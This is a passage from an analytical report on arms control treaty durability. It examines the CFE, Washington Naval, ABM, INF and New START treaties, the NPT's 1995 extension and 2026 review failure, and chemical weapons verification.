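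Part of the answer may be that the coding treats the three outside bodies as equals. NATO troops enforced the Kosovo agreement, while the hundreds of monitors in Ukraine had very little authority. As Charap and colleagues point out, the monitors had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, and the Minsk agreements provided no penalties and no procedure for settling disputes about incidents. The agreements also lacked any mechanism for renegotiation, so after missing the deadlines the parties made only a show of continuing the process.

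### The CFE Treaty and the problem of fixed ceilings

The CFE Treaty shows how numerical limits can fail even if every party keeps within them. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two groups on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example. The ceilings were meant to make a surprise attack impossible by denying either side a large advantage.

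The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side had been entitled to 20,000 tanks, and that the states changing sides held 4,000 of the eastern group's share. The balance would shift to 24,000 against 16,000, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, without anyone building a tank or breaking a rule, so inspectors would find no violation.

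In 1999 the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an adapted version that replaced the ceilings for each group of states with limits for individual states and territories. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023.

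An adjustment procedure might have let the parties update the ceilings without a new round of ratification, but only if both sides were willing to use it. Their dispute also went beyond the ceilings. Russia objected to NATO's growth, while NATO governments used ratification to put pressure on Russia over its troops abroad. The treaty's Joint Consultative Group handled technical and administrative questions and had no power to settle such a dispute.

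Another weakness of numerical limits is that states can still improve the quality of the weapons being counted. A newer tank counts the same as an old one. A cap on computing power would have a similar problem as chips and software improve. States can also move money into forces that the treaty doesn't cover.

Lippert goes further and blames the Russia-Ukraine war largely on the failure of arms control in Europe. That is hard to establish, because the quarrel over NATO and Ukraine could have caused both the war and the collapse of the CFE Treaty.

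### Party and ideology in Washington

Restraint between rivals also depends on each country's domestic politics. Researchers have used the same method, with yes-or-no scores, to compare 24 American decisions to make, reject, extend or leave arms treaties between 1963 and 2021. The United States supported the treaty in 15 cases, and in the other nine it refused to sign, withdrew a signature, failed to ratify or left.

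The comparison covers the president's party, the strength of conservative Republicans in the Senate, whether the Cold War had ended, and whether the treaty was one-sided. A treaty counts as one-sided if it gave a rival better terms, left out a major power, or had a member that both American parties agreed was cheating. Conservative strength is the number of Republican senators multiplied by the average conservatism of their voting records.

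Two combinations led the United States to reject or leave a treaty:

- A Republican president together with a strong conservative group in the Senate. This covers the decisions to leave the INF Treaty in 2018 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. It also covers three treaties that the United States declined to join or withdrew its signature from.
- A Democratic president together with a one-sided treaty. This covers the mine ban, the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests and the second SALT agreement, which Jimmy Carter stopped trying to ratify after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

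Democratic presidents supported every treaty that was not one-sided. Republican presidents supported treaties during the Cold War, when the conservative group was weaker. These patterns account for 21 of the 24 decisions. The other three have identical features, but the United States made a nuclear agreement with Moscow in two and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the third.

The three departures from treaties already in force matter most for durability. Republican presidents made all three, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found almost equal numbers of American withdrawals from international organisations under the two parties. The INF Treaty comes closest to allowing a direct comparison. In 2014, Barack Obama's administration accused Russia of violating it but stayed in and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Donald Trump's administration cited the same violation as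 a reason to leave. The circumstances differed, though, because by 2018 Russia was deploying the banned missile and NATO as a whole accepted the accusation.

The comparison includes only three departures, and the patterns explain just two of them. It also leaves out decisions to stay, such as those of a president who considers leaving a treaty every year but never does. Without those decisions, researchers can't use the comparison to estimate how much a change of party raises the risk of withdrawal.

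Another difficulty is that the threshold for a strong conservative group is its 1995 level, so strong groups appear only after the Cold War, when the Soviet danger had faded. Republican senators may have turned against arms treaties because their party became more conservative, because they no longer feared a nuclear war with Moscow, or both. The 24 decisions cannot separate these explanations.

The Senate had approved all three of the treaties that the United States left. Nyarko found that agreements with such approval tend to last longer. But although just over a third of senators can keep the United States from joining a treaty, in practice even a large majority may be unable to stop a president from leaving one. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and when Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

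## Case histories: naval and nuclear limits with expiry dates and exit clauses

Histories of single treaties can show how a clause affected a government's decision to stay or leave. Datasets and scored comparisons cannot, though they can show which clauses long-lived treaties tend to have. The five treaties below, all of which have ended, limited the main weapons of rival great powers, the kind of agreement that did worst in Lippert's comparison.

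| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended unless a party had given notice | Two years | Reports on ships, no inspectors | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | Satellites and other national means | The United States left in 2002 |
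| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | Inspections until 2001, then national means | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, extendable | Six months | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2026 |

### Battleships and two years' notice

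The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a costly battleship race among the victors of the First World War. It capped the replacement tonnage of each fleet's capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

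No inspectors checked these figures. A party that replaced a capital ship or aircraft carrier had to tell the others when it authorised the new ship, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship would be. Outsiders could usually tell that a battleship was being built, but they could not weigh it. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers by more than 1,000 tons.

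Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice at least two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after a party did. Notice from any one party would end it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Time reported that the whole world had long expected this.

The notice obliged the parties to hold a conference within a year. The 1930 London Naval Treaty, which extended limits to smaller warships, also required a conference in 1935 to draft a successor, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. The powers met in London that December. Japan demanded equality with the two largest navies and walked out in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships. It was to run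 until the end of 1942, and its text, also at the National Library of New Zealand, provided for a conference in 1941 on a replacement, but war broke out before then.

The two years' notice did give shipbuilders time to design a battleship and order its guns, but not to build one, since the Washington Treaty's replacement tables allow three years between laying a battleship's keel and completing it. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and the United States and Japan each began one that autumn. The treaty's reporting duties had lapsed by then, and Japan concealed that its new ship, the Yamato, would carry 18-inch guns.

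The treaty once had supporters inside the Japanese navy. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, signed it himself, but he died in 1923, and in 1933 and 1934 a later minister forced many of the officers who supported naval limits to retire. The review conferences gave those officers a cause to argue for in public, but also gave their opponents a fixed date to organise around.

### A commission that could settle small disputes

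The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles because each side expected the other to respond to such defences by building more missiles. Its text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), allowed each country two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.

Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and radars, and promised not to interfere with the other's or conceal anything from them. Officials from both countries could discuss ambiguous activities privately in a Standing Consultative Commission. The parties also had to review the treaty every five years. The 1974 protocol gave these reviews a practical use by letting each side move its one defended area, once, to the other permitted kind of location if it gave notice during a review year, though neither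 side did so.

An American account of the treaty's early years, reproduced by the Danish peace academy Fredsakademiet, describes the commission as a success. Whenever the United States raised a concern, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or supplied information that resolved it. The first review, in 1977, found that the treaty needed no amendment. However, the account gives only the American view of how American complaints were handled, and the early disputes were mostly about tests and construction that either government could easily change.

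The commission failed to resolve a larger dispute. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and agreed to dismantle it only in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy towards the West. Satellites alone could expose the breach because such a radar takes years to build. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

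The ABM Treaty had no adjustment procedure. Article XIV required amendments to enter into force in the same way as the treaty itself, which in practice meant another vote in the US Senate. In 1997 the two governments agreed how to distinguish permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from forbidden defences against long-range missiles, but the Senate never approved the agreement. The Clinton administration then proposed an amendment to allow a limited national missile defence, and Russia refused.

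George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, on 13 June 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In May, during the notice period, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012 but had no verification provisions of its own. The United States also used the notice period to prepare to build an interceptor site in Alaska, and started work there two days after the ABM Treaty ended.

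Six months' notice was far too short for Russia to develop a military response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Moscow had tied START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper nuclear cuts, to the survival of the ABM Treaty, and it declared itself free of START II the day after the United States left. The linkage had not deterred Washington, and both sides lost a second agreement. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as Russia's response to the 2002 withdrawal.

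### Inspections that ended on schedule

The INF Treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one missile factory in the other's country.

These inspection rights lasted 13 years, three while the missiles were destroyed and ten more to confirm that none reappeared. They ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban itself had no end date. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had handled questions from the inspections, lost most of its regular work and did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

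American officials later said that Russia had first flight-tested a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but settled neither complaint.

Inspectors might not have found the missile even if inspections had continued for longer, because the old rules covered declared sites and the two monitored factories, and a different company developed the new missile. But continued inspections would have kept officials from both countries in regular contact and the commission in use. Negotiators in 1987 had assumed that verification mattered most while there were missiles to destroy, but the temptation to build new ones came after the inspectors had left.

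The INF Treaty's six-month notice period had little effect in 2019. The United States announced its withdrawal in February and immediately suspended its obligations, citing the Russian breach. Russia then suspended its own. Neither government used the six months for serious negotiation. The Pentagon had already begun research on new missiles, and it tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

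Fielding such weapons took longer than testing them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which the INF Treaty would have banned, to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Japan in 2025. Russia had offered not to be the first to deploy missiles of this class in Europe or Asia, but NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed its own. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise.

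### New START: what the inspections supplied

START I, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, expired in December 2009 before its successor, New START, was finished, and inspections stopped. New START entered into force 14 months later, on 5 February 2011. Neither side exploited the gap, and both promised to keep to the spirit of the old treaty while they finished the new one. A treaty can therefore expire without much harm if both governments want the next one.

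New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a combined total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers. The launcher cap limited how large a lead either side could gain by breaching the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), it was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a sudden expansion.

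Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which satellites cannot do directly. The two governments also exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of movements and shared some measurements from missile tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) mentions that the rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape.

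Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told the Council that inspections help limit military budgets. Without inspections, intelligence agencies replace a narrow estimate of the other side's forces with a wide range. Commanders then plan for the upper end of that range and ask for more weapons. On this account, verification both catches cheating and weakens the domestic case for a larger force.

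Technical disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, considers such a body essential because no text is clear on every detail and inspectors inevitably disagree. One dispute, over how the United States had converted its launchers and bombers, lasted for years. To stay within the limits, the United States had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines and converted some bombers to non-nuclear roles. Russia complained from 2018 that it could not confirm that these changes met the treaty's requirements, while the United States maintained that it had followed the agreed procedures. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening the tubes after the treaty's end. The funding shows why Russia worried about how easily the work could be undone, though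 it does not prove an American breach.

### A pause that became a suspension

The parties stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, not by design as under the INF Treaty, and never resumed them. Once both sides had agreed to pause, restarting required a new decision from each, and by the time travel was possible again, Russia had invaded Ukraine. The commission was due to discuss a restart in Cairo in November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting the day before.

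In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if Britain and France were brought into arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. Either government could have left on three months' notice, but neither did. By suspending, Russia put pressure on Washington while promising to keep to the numerical limits.

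Russia seems to have mostly kept that promise. The State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits after the suspension. In its report for 2024, it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times. American intelligence reached this judgement without inspectors, so national means still had some value, but "may have exceeded" is the kind of uncertain estimate that Elliott describes. Restraint outlasted verification by about three years, perhaps because neither side had planned forces above the limits, but that period is too short to show whether restraint would have lasted.

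The suspension also reversed the kind of issue linkage that treaty designers hope for, because Russia withheld cooperation on weapons to gain something on other issues. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected "so-called compartmentalization", the Cold War habit of negotiating on nuclear arms separately from other disputes. Similarly, China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 because of arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

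### One extension, and then none

New START's expiry clause forced decisions in 2021 and 2026. For three years Donald Trump's first administration held few constructive arms control talks with Russia. In late 2020 it offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Joe Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire, and agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend it by the full five years. The treaty already provided for this extension, so Biden needed no new Senate vote.

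Timing saved New START. If it had entered into force in December 2010, when the Senate approved it, its first ten years would have ended while Trump was still president. The expiry date focused attention, and the pre-approved extension made it possible to act within two weeks. But the clause allowed only one extension, so a further legally binding term in 2026 would have required an amendment or a new treaty, which in practice meant a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

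In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and "modernized" agreement instead. American officials wanted one that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

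Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but on 17 February the American assistant secretary responsible for arms control, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no such agreement. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

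How stable this promise is depends on the response time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates what the United States could add:

| Step | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Load bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Put more warheads on submarine missiles | 400 to 500, realistically | Many months |
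| Put more warheads on land-based missiles and refill 50 empty silos | Up to 400 warheads | Several years for the silos |
| Reopen the disabled submarine tubes | No estimate | Several months, perhaps years |

Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and load hundreds of weapons onto bombers. Each country could therefore match much of the other's expansion within months, so a head start would matter less than it did for Britain or Japan in the 1930s. But extra warheads inside existing missiles are hard to see from space, and either government may begin loading them on suspicion alone. Gottemoeller warned the Senate shortly before the treaty expired that Russia could load its missiles faster than the United States could.

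### From expiry to Shenzhen

Diplomacy resumed slowly. On 25 September the White House said Trump had called for three-way arms control talks after a visit by Xi Jinping (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). Less than a month later, Ryabkov told reporters that Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control dialogue with the United States (РИА Новости, *Рябков*, 2026). The Trump administration nevertheless surprised many observers by pressing for talks on reductions at a meeting of the three leaders (Höller, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, 2026).

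Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Their statement promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. It also notes a possible change in China's position, since Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. In an interview that morning, Trump suggested that China might stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he said would be hard to do.

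After the meeting, Trump said a mutual limit would be difficult but that he would keep working on it (The Straits Times, *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear*, 2026). On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but that the three countries had scheduled no consultations on nuclear risks (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026).

Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the meeting a missed opportunity. He notes that the three powers, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and he proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while negotiations begin. Kimball advocates disarmament, but the absence of negotiations is not in dispute. The United States and Russia had largely drafted a successor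 to START I when it expired in 2009, but by the time of the Shenzhen meeting, more than nine months after New START expired, they had not begun to negotiate a replacement.

### What senators received for their votes

American presidents have often won support for nuclear limits by backing new nuclear weapons. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, supported the first SALT agreements only on condition that a new missile submarine, the Trident, and the B-1 bomber were funded. The agreements' five-year limits on offensive missiles lapsed long ago, but the Trident submarines are still in service and are now one of the main ways the United States could expand its deployed arsenal.

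Barack Obama promised a modernisation programme in return for New START. It included about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads, along with new submarines, bombers and missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. When New START expired, only two of the 13, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, were still senators.

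The spending proved more durable than support for the treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the modernisation programme will cost about $1 trillion over the next decade, and Congress has added a nuclear cruise missile for submarines to the original plan. None of this money depended on the treaty's survival. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension "naive" and argued that nobody could trust Russia to comply. The bargain evidently helped New START enter into force, but there is little sign that it gave those who benefited from the spending a reason to defend the treaty.

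It may have given them a reason to be cautious about a rapid expansion. Elliott expects the Pentagon to avoid anything that competes for money and staff with the replacement programmes, most of which are already late and over budget. Planners also designed those programmes for forces of the size New START allowed. A service that wants its new submarines on time may therefore resist extra work on the old ones. That interest supports restraint for some years, with or without a treaty, but it will weaken as the new weapons arrive.

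The Senate's resolution of approval also required the president to seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out. This condition helped win votes in 2010. Gottemoeller still treats it as a promise to keep and as the top American priority for new talks. By 2026 the omission had also become an argument against prolonging New START's limits. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference that Russia's larger stock of these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

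Presidents can also build a constituency for arms control inside the government. John F. Kennedy created an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, whose director reported to the president, and its officials could argue against the Pentagon during the SALT years. The State Department absorbed the agency in 1999 after pressure from Republican senators, two years before George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Bush might well have withdrawn anyway, but by then there was no separate agency to argue for staying.

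The loss of expertise is less visible. Elliott says that experienced negotiators and inspectors used to train their successors but no longer do. Neither the United States nor Russia had a standing secretariat to preserve this knowledge, because the commissions were made up of officials whom each government appointed and could reassign.

### Would any design have saved them?

A sceptic can explain all these endings without mentioning the treaties' clauses. Japan wanted a larger navy. The United States wanted defences against North Korean and Iranian missiles, and by 2001 Russia was too weak to punish it for leaving the ABM Treaty. China was building the kinds of missiles that the INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having, and later a much larger nuclear arsenal. On this view, the clauses affected only when each treaty ended and who had to give formal notice.

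The INF Treaty fits this explanation best. Longer inspections might have exposed the Russian missile sooner, but they could not have bound China. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban, and none did.

The timing of Japan's battleship building suggests that the Washington Treaty's fixed term helped restrain it. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, yet it laid down no new battleship until after the limits had expired. The treaty offered no lawful way out before the end of 1936 except suspension during a war. Japan's limited finances and its hope of a better ratio may also have held it back, but if power alone had decided the matter, Japan would have had little reason to wait.

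The ABM Treaty's ceiling on interceptors remained workable despite new technology. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty allowed at one site. But the treaty permitted a site only near the capital or around a field of missile silos, and Alaska qualified as neither. It also prohibited any defence of the whole country, as well as the ship-based and mobile systems that the Bush administration wanted to explore. A revised treaty could have allowed the interceptors that the United States built if Russia had accepted a national defence and the United States had accepted limits on future systems. A looser amendment rule would have removed the Senate's veto, but the two governments would still have disagreed about those terms.

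New START is the hardest case for the sceptic to explain. China's build-up, the war in Ukraine and Russia's suspension of the treaty all came before 2026, yet neither government used its right to withdraw on three months' notice. Russia offered to keep the limits for another year. The treaty expired on the date negotiators had chosen in 2010, without anyone having to act. Under an indefinite treaty, Trump would have had to announce a withdrawal from limits that Russia was offering to keep and most Americans wanted. He had been willing to do something similar with the INF Treaty, and in 2026 he may have refrained only because New START was about to expire anyway.

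## Case histories: weapons treaties with and without inspectors

Naval and nuclear limits between great powers depend on a few governments. Four other weapons treaties have between 162 and 193 members each, and none now has an end date. They differ mainly in who checks that members obey.

| Treaty | Who checks | Notice to leave | Members that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Three months | North Korea, 2003 |
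| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nobody; a support unit of about four people runs the meetings | Three months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Its own inspectorate, within a staff of about 500 | 90 days | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Members report on themselves, and campaigners watch them | Six months, longer in wartime | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, 2025–26 |

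The Soviet Union ran history's largest biological weapons programme while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention, which is as durable as the Chemical Weapons Convention if judged only by departures. A state that wants a banned weapon has little reason to leave a treaty if nobody checks compliance, since it can build the weapon while remaining a member.

### The NPT's borrowed inspectors

The NPT has no staff of its own. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The IAEA is older than the treaty and has its own budget and other work, so inspections continue even when the treaty's own meetings go badly. Article III also uses a form of issue linkage by barring members from supplying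 nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

For two decades inspectors mostly checked what governments declared. Iraq, a party to the NPT in good standing, secretly worked on enriching uranium in the 1980s, and outsiders learned the scale of the effort only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Each state decides whether to accept it. Adding these powers to the NPT would have been nearly impossible, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including every recognised nuclear power and every party on the IAEA's board.

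Nine states have nuclear weapons today. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) says that in 1968 people feared dozens would acquire them within a generation, and credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the institutions around it with preventing this. American protection also helped keep Germany and Japan from building a bomb, and many other members never had the money or the wish to build one.

### The bargain of 1995

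The treaty's first term ran for 25 years from 1970. Article X then required a conference at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to end it at once, so the deadline put pressure on the nuclear powers without threatening the immediate collapse that New START's expiry clause allowed.

The nuclear powers wanted the treaty to be permanent, and other members wanted something in return. In May 1995 the conference adopted a package without a vote. It made the treaty permanent, strengthened the five-yearly reviews, set principles for disarmament that included concluding a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

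Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. The Middle Eastern zone does not exist, and the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review over a proposed conference on it (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The first draft of the 2026 review document stated that the indefinite extension did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The final draft omitted that sentence, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

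States without nuclear weapons gave up most of their leverage in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely, because they could no longer threaten to withhold an extension. A series of 25-year terms would have preserved that leverage, but the next vote would have fallen in 2020, between two failed review conferences, and nobody can say how it would have gone. The treaty's main purpose is to assure neighbours that none of them is building a bomb, so a periodic risk of it ending might have done more harm than the lost leverage.

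### North Korea and the last day of notice

In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's nuclear complex and concluded that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the NPT. American diplomats used those months to negotiate, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended its notice. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze.

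That deal broke down in late 2002 over American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period and did not have to give notice again, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council a month later. The NPT's members never issued a joint statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

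The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no provision for pausing one. If the other parties had insisted in 1993 that North Korea revoke its notice, it would have had to give them another three months' notice in 2003. That might have allowed another round of bargaining, but it would not have given anyone time to match or destroy the programme, and North Korea's first nuclear test came more than three years later, in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test.

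When North Korea first used the exit clause, in 1993, the notice period gave diplomats a deadline, and the freeze that followed held back the country's plutonium production for eight years. Ahlström's judgement that the clause restrained nobody in 2003 leaves out this earlier use. Inspectors had supplied the evidence that started the talks, but they could not impose a penalty severe enough to keep North Korea in the treaty.

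### What review conferences do when they fail

The NPT's members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. By custom, they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early and then cut it from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The cuts included references to a successor to New START and criticism of growing arsenals. Paragraphs on North Korea and on the occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia were also removed, apparently because Russia objected.

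In the last dispute, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so no government had to block it in public. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, writes that everyone in the hall was disappointed, but many of the treaty's usual supporters had stopped caring whether such a weak text passed.

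The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to fail, after those in 2015 and 2022. The 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The next conference is due in 2031.

One modest form of accountability was lost because it was tied to an unrelated dispute. The draft would have had the nuclear powers report on their own disarmament for discussion in the next review cycle, though Elbahtimy notes that late changes confined this to a private session. The United States, with Japan's support, tried to save the part on strengthening reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed it.

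Whether a failed review weakens the treaty itself is harder to settle. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that every legal duty remains in force, and the IAEA's inspectors can work without a final document. NTI compares the reviews to the annual climate summits, which often produce weak results but keep governments talking within one framework. Elbahtimy calls such arguments "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from its members' continued acceptance, which is weaker when they cannot even agree on what the treaty is for.

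The record doesn't strongly support either view. No state has left the NPT since the run of failures began, but a successful conference did not secure much restraint either. The 2000 conference agreed a document that called for preserving the ABM Treaty, and 19 months later the United States gave notice that it was leaving that treaty. Similarly, in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory groups, review raised what players promised more reliably than what they gave. The failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026 look more like the result of wars and rivalries than a cause of decay, though public disagreement every five years does not help a treaty that already has doubters.

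Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames what governments ask of the conference. A meeting that needs consensus will almost certainly deadlock if it has to take sides on a current war. The 1985 review also met in a bad year. Arsenals were near their Cold War peak, and Israel's attack on a safeguarded Iraqi reactor was still a recent grievance. But Washington and Moscow chose to keep their disputes out of the review, and the members reached agreement. Both superpowers wanted the treaty to appear to be working. In 2026, the United States, Russia and China were unwilling to give up much for that.

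### Chemical weapons: destruction under supervision

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest verification system of the four. Inspectors from its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, watched governments destroy their stocks, and they also visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023, eight states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. Russia and the United States, which held most of them, finished years after the treaty's final deadline of 2012.

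Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical weapons stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to cut its own stockpile deeply, so inspectors did not persuade the two largest owners to disarm. Inspection let each see the other finish, during a quarter of a century in which relations went from friendly to hostile. Without it, either government could have used suspicion of the other as a reason to stop.

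Issue linkage also gave the treaty a domestic constituency, which arms treaties usually lack. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so American firms that sold ordinary chemicals stood to lose business if their government refused to join. The main association of American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost its firms hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales, and it campaigned for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

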